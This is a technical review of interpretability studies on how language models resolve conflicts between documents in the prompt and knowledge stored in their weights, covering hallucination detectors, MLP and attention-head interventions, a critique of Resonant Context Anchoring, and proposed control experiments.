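The combined scores detect hallucinations moderately well. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen truthful one, where guessing would give 0.5. These results are for RAGTruth, with scores computed token by token.

| Model | Knowledge score only | Context score only | Both |
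|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.695 | 0.723 | 0.733 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.721 | 0.804 | 0.818 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.610 | 0.734 | 0.752 |

Adding the knowledge score to the context score raised the result by less than 0.02 in each model. The knowledge score mattered more on Dolly, where it was slightly better than the context score for two of the three models. The best settings for Llama-3-8B on RAGTruth used 30 of its 32 MLPs, so the detector didn't depend on a small group of late MLPs in that model.

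Yeh and colleagues retested the detector and got similar results on RAGTruth. On another dataset, HalluRAG, it scored 0.68 for Llama-2-7B and 0.79 for Mistral-7B. A measure of the model's uncertainty about its answer, which doesn't separate context from memory, scored 0.91 and 0.92.

In *InterpDetect*, Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied Sun and colleagues' scores to a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, and to questions about companies' financial reports. They computed the scores for whole sentences and labeled hallucinations with a specialized detector and two language models. They then removed answers whose labels disagreed too much, which left 1,852.

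The main pattern reappeared. Every head had a higher context score on truthful text, and late MLPs had higher knowledge scores on hallucinated text. But Tan and colleagues found no link between the heads' context scores and their tendency to copy, whereas Sun and colleagues had found one in Llama. The explanation's claims about copying heads may therefore not apply to other model families.

Financial questions also show why a hallucination need not come from stored knowledge. In one example, the model divides −2,161 by 10,327 and gets −20.7% instead of −20.9%. An MLP that contributes to a faulty calculation would change the predicted words and get a high knowledge score, even though the model hasn't recalled any fact about the company.

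Tan and colleagues trained a classifier on the scores from all heads and MLPs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hallucinations it catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, was 74.7% on Qwen's own answers. They then ran answers written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini through Qwen and used Qwen's internal scores to judge them. The F1 score was 75.4%, with 94% of hallucinations caught and 63% of warnings correct.

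This second result is useful in practice, but it weakens the case that detecting hallucinations shows what causes them. Qwen's MLPs can't have caused GPT-4.1 mini's hallucinations, so the scores must partly reflect properties of the text, such as how closely a sentence resembles the documents or how predictable it is. A detector based on these scores could therefore work well even if large MLP outputs played no part in causing the hallucinations.

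### Weakening selected MLPs

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, provide better evidence about stored answers because they first tested what Llama-3-8B-Instruct had stored. They asked the model each question five times without documents and kept the questions to which it gave the same answer at least three times. From these, they selected the questions where two other language models agreed that this answer conflicted with an accurate document. They could then measure separately how often the model followed the document and how often it repeated its stored answer.

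Huang and colleagues counted active neurons to choose which MLPs to weaken. In some layers, a larger share of neurons had positive activations when the model's stored answer conflicted with the document. These layers were typically 60–85% of the way through the model, and the pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B. The count doesn't reflect how strongly a neuron fires or what it adds to the residual stream, so it measures neither the norm nor the direction of the MLP's output.

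*ParamMute* then multiplied the outputs of the selected MLPs by factors from 0 to 1.25. The smaller the factor, the less likely the model was to give stored answers that conflicted with the document, while a factor of 1.25 made those answers more likely. This is direct evidence that these MLPs support the stored answers. The effect on answers that agreed with the document is unclear, because the paper describes it as an improvement in one passage and a slight deterioration in another.

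The full method removes the outputs of eight MLPs and trains the model to prefer the document. The table compares its average results on six question-answering datasets with those of several alternatives.

| Version | Followed document | Repeated stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4% | 10.9% |
| Selected MLPs removed, no training | 68.6% | 6.3% |
| Training only | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Selected MLPs removed, with training | 69.5% | 6.2% |
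| Random MLPs removed, with training | 67.7% | 7.2% |
| Attention layers removed, with training | 68.4% | 6.8% |

Without training, removing the selected MLPs made the model follow the document on about 5 more questions in 100. Most of this increase matched a fall in stored answers, as expected if those MLPs had supplied a competing signal. After training, removing them reduced stored answers by another 0.8 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model followed the document.

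The controls suggest that it matters which MLPs are removed, though the differences are small. Removing random MLPs reduced stored answers no further than training alone did. Removing attention layers reduced them slightly further, which fits better with the finding that some attention heads also retrieve stored facts than with the view that attention supplies only context.

Removing an MLP doesn't isolate the effect of its output's length, so these results don't show that the selected MLPs had unusually long outputs. When Huang and colleagues removed ten or more MLPs, the model followed the document much less often. The model needs some of its MLPs in order to use the context, even when the context conflicts with its memory.

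### The signal submergence hypothesis

In *Resonant Context Anchoring*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a specific way that stored knowledge could swamp context. They suggest that when a model ignores a document, it has usually attended to the right tokens, but those tokens' value vectors are too short compared with what the MLPs add.

They describe the residual stream h at each position as approximately the sum of two perpendicular parts:

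h ≈ P_ctx(h) + P_param(h)

P_ctx projects h onto a contextual subspace, spanned by the evidence in the prompt, and P_param projects it onto a parametric subspace, encoded in the model's weights. If the parametric projection is much longer than the contextual one, the model follows its stored knowledge. Zhao and colleagues call this signal submergence.

The paper gives no procedure for finding either subspace and reports no measured norms of the two parts. Its central claim, that ‖P_param(h)‖ is much larger than ‖P_ctx(h)‖ when models ignore documents, is therefore an assumption rather than an experimental result. Measuring the norms would require a way to separate the two parts, which may be difficult because the MLP in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B also used nearly all the directions that attention used.

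Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *TPA*, call the division between MLP knowledge and retrieved documents incomplete. They divide each token's probability among seven sources, including the user's question, the text generated so far and the final normalization. For example, an attention head that copies a word from the model's own earlier output uses neither the document nor, in any simple sense, stored knowledge.

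Even a correct measurement of the two norms would not determine the answer, because it leaves out the signal-to-noise ratio along the readout direction.

### How Resonant Context Anchoring amplifies context

The method makes the value vectors of high-scoring tokens longer. Zhao and colleagues keep the usual attention weights but also use each token's score s, from before the softmax, to calculate a gain for that token:

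gain = 1 + γ · softplus(s), where softplus(s) = ln(1 + e^s)

The number γ sets the strength of the intervention. Softplus is close to zero for very negative scores and close to s for large positive ones. At γ = 0.04, the setting chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, the gains are:

| Score s | softplus(s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.028 |
| 5 | 5.007 | 1.200 |

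The head then adds up the value vectors v_i using both the usual attention weights A_i and the gains:

head output before W_O = Σ_i A_i · (1 + γ · softplus(s_i)) · v_i

Zhao and colleagues derive from this that the signal-to-noise ratio must rise. They define the signal as the norm of the weighted sum of the relevant tokens' value vectors, and the noise as the norm of what irrelevant tokens and stored knowledge contribute. If the relevant tokens have similar scores, the method multiplies the signal by about 1 + γψ, where ψ is their average softplus. If irrelevant tokens have clearly negative scores and the MLP outputs stay the same, the noise hardly changes. The ratio then becomes

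new ratio ≈ (1 + γψ) × old ratio.

With scores of 5 and γ = 0.04, it rises by 20%.

The algebra is correct, but most of the conclusion is built into these assumptions. The MLP outputs don't stay the same, because every MLP takes as input a stream that the stronger attention output has already changed. Irrelevant tokens don't necessarily have negative scores. The ratio also compares norms rather than components along the direction that decides the answer.

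A 20% gain is also small compared with the imbalance the hypothesis describes. In the Colosseum example, the context adds 2 in favor of "Paris" and everything else adds −3. Multiplying the context's contribution by 1.2 changes the total from −1 to −0.6, so the model still answers "Rome". Reversing the answer directly would take a factor of more than 1.5. The method acts in many heads and layers, so its effects may add up, but a gain this small is most likely to reverse answers that were already close.

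### Results on conflicting and ordinary questions

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct and compared it with ordinary generation, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. In two of the tests, the prompt conflicts with what the model has memorized. In NQ-Swap, the model answers questions about Wikipedia passages in which the correct answer has been replaced with another name, and it should give the replacement. In MemoTrap, the model is told to finish well-known sayings in an unfamiliar way.

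| Test | 8B, ordinary | 8B, amplified | 70B, ordinary | 70B, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap, exact match | 60.62% | 64.54% | 76.11% | 77.46% |
| MemoTrap, micro accuracy | 64.40% | 65.77% | 66.52% | 77.35% |
| MemoTrap, macro accuracy | 65.86% | 66.69% | 68.47% | 75.58% |

On news summaries, two automatic measures of factual consistency also rose. In the 8B model, one went from 47.61 to 50.14 and the other from 58.20 to 59.45. The 70B model improved less, by 0.4 and 0.8 points.

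The method hardly affected accuracy on questions without relevant documents, which changed from 56.58% to 56.52% on TriviaQA and from 26.64% to 26.59% on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to low attention scores, which keep the gains close to 1. They describe the method as amplifying only document tokens, which would leave nothing to amplify in a prompt without documents, but their formula covers every token in the prompt, including the question and any attention sink. Either way, the result shows that the method does little harm in such cases, but it doesn't test whether stored knowledge swamps information in documents.

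The effect of γ on NQ-Swap was not steady:

| γ | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.62% | 76.11% |
| 0.02 | 62.15% | 76.85% |
| 0.04 | 64.54% | 77.20% |
| 0.05 | 64.10% | 77.46% |
| 0.08 | 62.80% | 76.90% |
| 0.10 | 58.40% | 73.50% |
| 0.12 | 52.10% | 68.20% |

At γ = 0.12, a token with a score of 5 has a gain of 1.6. According to the derivation, the signal-to-noise ratio should then be higher than at any smaller γ, but the 8B model did 8.5 points worse than with no amplification. Text quality also fell sharply above γ = 0.1. The contextual signal may have been strong enough by then, but the altered attention outputs may have disrupted other things the model needs to produce an answer.

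The headline results for NQ-Swap are the highest values in this table, so Zhao and colleagues appear to have chosen γ on the same test they used to report the improvement. That makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new questions, especially in the 70B model, where the improvement is only 1.35 points. Neighboring γ settings also beat ordinary generation, so picking the best one probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

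Exact match also doesn't show what the wrong answers were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the 8B model's failures on NQ-Swap, about 40% of the questions, as cases where it gave its stored answer over the passage's. But some may be correct answers with extra words, or the wrong name from the passage. Counting stored answers separately, as Huang and colleagues did, would show whether amplification reduced the influence of memory.

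### Longer outputs or sharper attention

Zhao and colleagues describe their method as increasing the strength of the signal without changing where the model attends. The attention weights that softmax produces do stay the same, but the head's output is the same as if they had changed. Let g_i be the gain of token i and Z the average gain, weighted by attention:

Z = Σ_i A_i g_i

Dividing each product A_i g_i by Z gives new weights B_i = A_i g_i / Z, which are positive and add up to 1. The amplified output is then

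Σ_i A_i g_i v_i = Z · Σ_i B_i v_i.

Amplifying the value vectors is the same as attending with the weights B_i and then multiplying the head's whole output by Z. Because the gain rises with the score, the new weights shift attention toward the tokens that already had the most. The method therefore both sharpens attention and lengthens the head's output vector.

Suppose a head has one relevant token with a score of 5 and 100 irrelevant tokens with a score of 0. The relevant token starts with 59.7% of the attention. At γ = 0.04, Z is about 1.13, and the token's share under the new weights is 63.4%. The table shows the two changes separately.

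| Version | Relevant token | All other tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.597 | 0.403 | 1.48 |
| Longer output only | 0.676 | 0.455 | 1.48 |
| Sharper attention only | 0.634 | 0.366 | 1.73 |
| Both, as in the method | 0.717 | 0.414 | 1.73 |

Only the sharper attention improves the ratio between the relevant token and the others. The longer output strengthens the head relative to the MLPs and the rest of the stream, so it is the only one of the two changes that tests whether MLP outputs swamp the context. The method always makes both changes together, so we can't tell from a higher NQ-Swap score which one helped.

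Some evidence suggests that attention itself could be the problem. In *CoDA*, Shi, Xie and colleagues also describe stored knowledge as overwhelming the context, but they find that hallucinated and factual tokens differ in how selectively the middle and late layers attend to the context. If attention is less selective when models hallucinate, sharpening it could help even if every attention output already had a large enough norm.

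*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that increasing attention to the answer in a document can make a model give that answer instead of its stored one. One head already attended strongly to the right words even when the model answered from memory, so the information about where to look was available inside the model. Telling the model in the prompt which words this head attended to improved its answers by up to 9%. The experiment that increased attention doesn't separate the effect of sharper attention from the effect of a longer contribution to the residual stream, because a larger attention weight on a token also makes that token's contribution longer.

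Another problem with the gain is that it depends on the absolute level of a head's scores, while softmax depends only on the differences between them. Adding the same number to every score can therefore change the gain, even though it leaves the attention weights unchanged. If every score in the earlier table were 10 higher, the gains would be 1.20, 1.40 and 1.60 instead of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.20. If every score were 10 lower, all three gains would be almost exactly 1.

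Two heads could therefore produce identical outputs in the original model but be amplified very differently. A score of zero has no fixed meaning as a boundary between relevant and irrelevant text, although the method treats it roughly as one. Part of the method's effect may come from strengthening heads whose scores happen to be high for every token, whether or not those heads carry useful context.

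### Experiments that could separate the explanations

A useful control would keep the ordinary attention weights and multiply each head's output by Z, about 1.13 in the example. If this alone produced most of the improvement on NQ-Swap, the attention outputs had probably been too weak relative to the rest of the stream. A second version could use the same factor for all heads to check whether the improvement depends on strengthening particular ones.

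The opposite control would sharpen attention without increasing the norm of its output. The model would attend with the weights B_i, then rescale the output to its original norm. The rescaling is necessary because value vectors cancel less when a head concentrates on fewer tokens, which makes the output larger. *COMPASS* (2025) describes adding a number b to the scores of document tokens before softmax, which multiplies their weights by e^b before normalization. Adding the logarithm of each token's gain to its score would give exactly the weights B_i. If this control worked as well as the full method, there would be no need to assume that MLP outputs had swamped the context.

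A third experiment would weaken the MLPs slightly and leave attention alone. At the final readout, multiplying all attention contributions by 1.13 has the same effect on which answer ranks first as dividing the embedding and all MLP contributions by 1.13, provided the contributions don't otherwise change. In a real model, later layers respond to the scaling and their contributions change, so the two experiments wouldn't match exactly. But if long MLP outputs are outweighing the context, reducing them by about 12% should also make more answers follow the document. Huang and colleagues removed eight MLPs completely, which is too large a change to test this.

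It would also help to subtract the average score from every score in a head, but only when calculating the gain. This would remove the arbitrary offset without changing the ordinary attention weights. In each of these experiments, researchers could record the reading along the direction that separates the two answers, first with "Paris" in the story and then with "Madrid". The difference between the readings would show how much the contextual signal had grown, and the part common to both would show whether the preference for "Rome" had weakened.

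## Experiments that trace conflicts between context and stored knowledge

Some experiments trace where in the network the stored answer enters when it conflicts with the context, and whether the context could have prevented it. Amplifying or removing an output can change a model's answer without showing why the answer didn't follow the prompt.

### Three accounts of an ignored prompt

In the Colosseum example, the context adds 2 in favor of "Paris", everything else adds −3, and the model answers "Rome". There are at least three possible reasons:

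- **Weak signal:** the heads found "Paris", but what they added is too small relative to the rest of the stream.
- **Competing signal:** stored knowledge pushes toward "Rome" harder than the context pushes toward "Paris", whatever the lengths of the vectors.
- **Late suppression:** reading the story normally makes the model recall less about the real Colosseum, but here the story's information reached the word "Colosseum" after the recall had taken place.

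The total is −1 in every case, so it helps to compare each case with a similar prompt on which the model follows the story. In this invented example, the total for the successful prompt is always +1.

| Account | Push from context, success and failure | Push from everything else, success and failure | Stored push in the successful case if the story is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | +4 and +2 | −3 and −3 | −3 |
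| Competing signal | +2 and +2 | −1 and −3 | −1 |
| Late suppression | +2 and +2 | −1 and −3 | −3 |

The accounts also predict different results from interventions. If the signal is too weak, shortening other long outputs could help even if they don't favor "Rome", because normalization would then shrink the signal less. If the problem is a competing signal, the fix requires removing the outputs that favor "Rome", which may be short. If suppression matters, preventing the word "Colosseum" from attending to the story should make "Rome" more likely, even though the last token can still attend to the story directly.

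Strengthening attention to the context should help under all three accounts, so the success of a method like Resonant Context Anchoring doesn't show which one is right.

### Attention heads that retrieve stored facts

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced conflicts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In a typical prompt, they told the model that the capital of France is Rome, then asked it for the capital of France. They used only countries whose capital the model could name without the false statement.

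They zeroed attention or MLP outputs in five neighboring layers at a time. In GPT-2 XL, MLPs mattered mainly in the early layers, while attention mattered mainly at the last token in the middle and late layers. They suggest that early MLPs add stored attributes to the vectors of words such as "France", and that late attention then carries one of these attributes to the last token.

Next, they blocked the last token's attention to particular words. When the model was answering "Paris", blocking attention to "Rome" in the false statement made "Paris" more likely, while blocking attention to "France" made it less likely. Attention had apparently been carrying a stored fact from "France" to the last token.

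Jin and colleagues distinguish memory heads, which support the stored answer, from context heads, which support the prompt's answer. They located both kinds by changing one head's output at a time, then zeroed the outputs of the heads that worked against the desired answer.

| Model | Stored answers, before and after removing context heads | Prompt's answers, before and after removing memory heads |
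|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |

Across eight models, the averages rose from 49.7% to 93.7% for stored answers and from 50.3% to 88.8% for the prompt's answers.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the swamping concern, in which large MLP outputs overwhelm small attention outputs. Removing memory heads reduces what attention contributes and leaves every MLP in place, yet Llama-2-7B then followed the prompt almost every time. Much of the competition seems to be between attention heads, which fits the competing-signal account, although the experiment didn't measure the length of any head's output vector.

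Conflicts within stored knowledge may work similarly. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces them to some of the attention heads in the last few layers of four models. It tentatively suggests that the answer depends on which retrieval circuit the prompt activates most strongly.

### Heads that change sides

The division into memory heads and context heads depended on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked a small Gemma model for capitals under two kinds of conflict. In one, a single sentence gave the wrong city, and in the other, a coherent paragraph supported the wrong city with further details.

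They removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much removing each one raised the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence conflict. The table shows the change for the top four heads.

| Head | Single false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

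Li and colleagues call these the leading context heads because removing them promotes the contextual answer. Jin and colleagues would call them memory heads because they suppress that answer when present. The effect of two of the four heads reversed when the false claim came with a supporting paragraph.

Li and colleagues also zeroed whole layers and components. When the prompt included a supporting paragraph, removing almost any of them made the stored answer more likely. This is weaker evidence, because the unmodified model gave the stored answer only 1.1% of the time in this condition, so almost any damage could raise that figure. General damage doesn't explain the head results as easily, because removing two of the four heads made the prompt's answer more likely in both conditions.

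Removing several helpful heads together didn't reliably raise the probability of the stored answer further. With a supporting paragraph, that probability was 0.03 in the original model, 0.12 without the best head, 0.24 without the best three and 0.14 without the best ten. Li and colleagues attribute this to later heads changing their behavior when their input changes.

Their remedy runs the model twice, saving the selected heads' outputs during an ordinary run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. With supporting paragraphs, this raised the Gemma model's average accuracy on stored facts from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for a version that intervenes in a single run.

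Li and colleagues also analyze a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs. Its second head can both copy a word from the prompt and recall a stored fact. In a conflict, the model gives the stored answer if

exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄.

C₁ and C₂ set the attention scores of the word to copy and of the subject of the stored fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly the head's output then favors each answer. With C₁ = 2, C₂ = 3 and C₃ = C₄ = 1, the two sides are 7.4 and 20.1, so the stored answer wins. Raising C₁ by slightly more than 1 or multiplying C₃ by slightly more than 2.7 would reverse the result. The relative strength of the two signals decides the answer, but both come from a single attention head, so a conflict between context and memory doesn't require an MLP.

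### Why two fixed subspaces don't fit

The hypothesis behind Resonant Context Anchoring is that the residual stream divides into a contextual subspace and a parametric one. But an attention head writes to the same subspace in every prompt. If removing the head shifts the output toward the context in one prompt and toward stored knowledge in another, that subspace can't be purely contextual or purely parametric.

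Dividing a head's subspace more finely might separate the two roles, but the same token can be the stored answer in one prompt and the contextual answer in another. "Rome" is the stored answer in the Colosseum story and the contextual answer in the false statement about France, and the output layer uses the same direction for it in both cases. A fixed projection that classified a push toward "Rome" as either memory or context would therefore be wrong for one of the prompts.

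A model could still have a representation of which source to trust that is separate from the answers. Two studies from 2026 looked for one.

### Directions that affect which source wins

Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, examined the directions that have little effect on the output layer's logits. They applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix and called the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values the "dark space". It has 205 directions in the models discussed here.

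In layers 20–23, they shuffled the dark part of the stream among all of a prompt's tokens except the first, then rescaled each vector to its original length. As a control, they shuffled a part of the stream that the output layer reads more strongly, chosen so that shuffling it did equal damage on ordinary text. The table shows how often the model assigned a higher probability to the task's correct answer than to the alternative. On NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, the correct answer is the one in the passage.

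| Test | Qwen3-8B, unmodified | Control | Dark part shuffled | Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | Control | Dark part shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap (passage) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA (passage) | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Facts about cities (memory) | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, a part of the residual stream that has little direct effect on the output was vital for using the passage but almost irrelevant to recalling facts. The effect was much smaller in Llama. Shuffling this part also made the stored answer more likely, but it raised the probability of an unrelated wrong answer almost as much. The model seems to have lost access to the passage, with no specific shift toward the stored answer.

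Kuleshova and colleagues also multiplied the dark part of the vector by 1 + α and the rest by 1 − α, then restored the vector's original length. Both models followed the passage more often. In Llama, the benefit peaked at around α = 0.2, where the dark part was 1.5 times its original length relative to the rest, and then declined. This supports the weak-signal account better than most amplification experiments do, because the total length stayed fixed. But MLPs write to the dark space as well as attention, and the experiment also weakened everything outside it.

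Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, varied how authoritatively prompts stated the same false claim. One prompt stated that the grass is definitely purple, while another called this an unverified rumor. In each layer, they computed a direction for authority by taking the average difference in activations between authoritative and doubtful prompts whose claims were true. They then swapped the values along this direction between paired prompts with false claims, in eight layers.

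The exchange shifted the models' choices by a combined 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in a Qwen model, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. These figures add the effects of both halves of the exchange, so a perfect swap would score 200%. On average, each half shifted choices by about 15–34% of the gap. Exchanging values along random directions had almost no effect.

The direction was also specific to the task. When Shih and colleagues applied the direction from questions about colors to questions about materials, it closed 9% of the gap, compared with 57% for the materials task's own direction. For questions about states and countries, they could use one task's direction to decode authority almost perfectly in the other, but editing a single layer along that direction hardly changed the answers. This method did not find a general switch between context and memory, though the models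 may still have one.

In Qwen, the effect on answers peaked around layers 18–20. The MLPs' contributions were also strongest there, but the effect did not require them.

### Less recall when the context has the answer

The late-suppression account assumes that models recall less when the prompt supplies an answer. In *From RAGs to rich parameters*, Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in Llama-2-7B and Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. They asked both models factual questions with and without a short context written by GPT-4.

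They used causal tracing, a form of activation patching that adds noise to part of the prompt, restores one internal vector, and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. In Llama, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered 0.2 on average without context and 0.0375 with it. This comparison used 50 prompts. In one condition the noise covered the context as well as the subject, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable.

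Wadhwa and colleagues also measured the length of the weighted value outputs that individual tokens contributed to the last token. They averaged only the largest 5% of these lengths because most layers contributed almost nothing.

| Source of the contribution | Llama-2-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the question, no context | 9.0 | 72.6 |
| Subject in the question, with context | 5.6 | 10.7 |
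| Answer in the context | 7.1 | 20.9 |

When the prompt included context, the answer's contribution was only 1.3 times as long as the subject's in Llama. But blocking attention to the answer lowered the predicted word's probability by about 20%, while blocking attention to the subject lowered it by less than 5%.

However, this isn't a test of conflict, because the context contained the true answer. The prompt also told the model to use the context and not its prior knowledge. The results show that recall can become less important when it isn't needed, but not that context can overcome a stored answer that contradicts it.

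### The same building as a name and as a picture

Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, most directly test whether the timing of the context matters. They studied vision-language models, which turn an image into a sequence of vectors and process them in the same layers as text. Every prompt began with a false written statement. For example, a prompt might state that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then present the tower by name or in a picture and ask where it is.

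Their benchmark has 37,970 pairs of an entity and a false statement: 2,856 about celebrities, 16,230 about buildings and 18,884 about artworks. For each model, they kept only cases where it recognized the picture and, without the false statement, answered correctly both when given the name and when given the picture. This left roughly 1,100 to 2,600 pairs per model. The table shows how often seven models gave the stored answer on the three questions with the largest differences.

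| Model | Building's country, name / picture | Artist, name / picture | Occupation, name / picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.23% / 83.04% | 5.56% / 37.41% | 9.65% / 24.56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.59% / 2.94% | 13.10% / 6.67% | 11.57% / 13.22% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 88.76% / 98.88% | 25.93% / 74.54% | 48.91% / 77.17% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 91.11% / 98.33% | 37.40% / 84.73% | 59.80% / 74.51% |
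| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 21.81% / 34.80% | 3.95% / 52.19% | 25.61% / 60.67% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.88% / 83.39% | 24.24% / 63.64% | 42.95% / 59.94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 35.17% / 55.51% | 14.52% / 24.45% | 14.37% / 21.56% |

Gemma-3-12B almost always followed the statement about a building's location when the question named the building, but usually didn't when the question showed a picture of it. The comparison used 224 pairs, but the difference is much too large to be chance. However, Ministral-3-8B gave the stored location 88.76% of the time even when the question named the building, and Gemma-3-27B responded almost the same way to names and pictures. For some questions, such as a celebrity's year of birth, most models followed the statement in both cases.

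To find the source of the stored answers, Paraselli and colleagues removed the MLP outputs at the tokens of the name or picture, five layers at a time. They did this in the smallest model of each family and measured the margin

M = ln P(stored answer) − ln P(contextual answer).

For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 give a margin of about 2.1. For pictures, removing early MLPs in Gemma and Qwen, or those around layers 9–14 in Ministral, shifted the margin strongly toward the context. The margin changed much less for names. MLPs therefore supplied much of the stored answer for pictures but little of it for names, even though they normally help recall facts about both.

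This could mean that recall from a name is weaker to begin with, or that the false statement suppresses that recall. To find out which, Paraselli and colleagues prevented the tokens of the name or picture from attending to the false statement in every layer from the first up to a chosen one. They left all other attention unchanged, so the last token could still read the statement directly.

For names, this shifted the margin strongly toward the stored answer. They then repeated the experiment, but replaced the MLP outputs at the name's tokens with those from an ordinary run. Most of the shift disappeared, even though those tokens still couldn't attend to the statement. Attention had therefore affected the answer mainly by changing what the MLPs added. For pictures, neither step made much difference.

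The restored MLP outputs came from a run in which the name could attend to the statement, so they might carry the contextual answer rather than merely lack the stored one. The removal experiment makes this less likely, because removing the MLPs at the name's tokens should have shifted the margin toward the stored answer if they had strongly supported the contextual one. They may still do both to some extent, since removing one to three MLPs in Gemma slightly favored the stored answer for pictures.

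### Giving the picture a head start

Paraselli and colleagues suggest that pictures fail to trigger suppression because the model takes longer to identify what they show. By the time the picture's vectors represent the Eiffel Tower in a form that matches the written name, the MLPs have already added the tower's stored location.

They tested this by taking the picture's vectors from a later layer, in a run without the false statement, and copying them into the first layer. This made the later layers' results available from the start. In all three models, the rate of stored answers fell toward the rate for names. Copying from the last layers sometimes produced unrelated answers, but the rate also fell when they copied from somewhat earlier layers.

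They also reversed the pattern by replacing the name in the false statement with a picture, so that the statement placed the pictured entity in Tokyo. The models now gave more stored answers when the question used the name, and fewer when it showed the same picture. A different picture of the same entity reduced stored answers less. These results make it unlikely that pictures simply produce stronger signals than words. The outcome seems to depend on whether the model can match the entity in the question with the one in the statement early enough.

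Asking the models to reason in writing before answering didn't remove the gap. In Ministral-3-8B, it reduced the rate of stored answers by about 29 percentage points for both names and pictures, so the gap remained at about 31 points.

Blocking attention to the statement shifted Gemma-3-27B toward stored answers for pictures as well as names, as expected if this model suppresses recall in time for both. But late suppression doesn't obviously explain why Ministral-3-8B usually kept its stored location for a building when the question named the building.

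### What predicts whether models follow the prompt

Behavioral studies show how much the outcome can vary within a single model. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 text models with up to 32 billion parameters on false statements about capitals and five other kinds of fact. Larger models tended to give stored answers more often (a rank correlation of 0.53), partly because small models often haven't stored the fact.

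In 17 of the 31 models, stored answers were clearly more common for countries that people write about often. The largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed no such relationship. Training after the initial stage lowered the share of stored answers by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3, but raised it by 20.9 points in the Ministral models trained to follow instructions.

The wording of the prompt had the largest effect. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when a plain question followed the false statement, but did so 95% of the time when the same statement was followed by "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name.

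Adding irrelevant text had mixed effects. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant biology between the false statement and the question. The share of contextual answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but fell by 39 percentage points in one Ministral model. If the problem were mainly that attention spreads over more tokens and weakens the contextual signal, we would expect the share to fall in both models.

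All 31 models followed the context more often when a coherent paragraph supported the false answer, but longer text does not always have this effect. Llama-2-7B gave the stored capital 95.5% of the time when Jin and colleagues had an AI model rewrite the false statement as a document, but never gave it with the supporting paragraphs used by Li and colleagues.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five larger chat models on 450 factual questions. In the first version, the models saw one false sentence before each question and nearly always followed it, though Llama 4 Maverick resisted more often on well-known facts. In the second, the models first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence. The third used 100 of the questions and instructed the models to use their own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

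| Model | After answering, little-known facts | After answering, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

When instructed to rely only on the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. The false sentence and the weights were the same in both cases, so a fixed imbalance between the sizes of attention and MLP outputs can't explain such a large change. The instructions could, however, change the sizes of particular contributions.

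### How well each account fits

Few of the experiments that looked inside models measured size at all, and only one of them used images.

| Study | Input | What it measured about size |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Text | Nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Text | Nothing |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | Text | Length of single tokens' attention contributions, without a conflict |
| Kuleshova and colleagues | Text | Share of the stream's length in the dark space |
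| Shih and colleagues | Text | How strongly MLPs wrote near the most important layers |
| Paraselli and colleagues | Text and images | Nothing |

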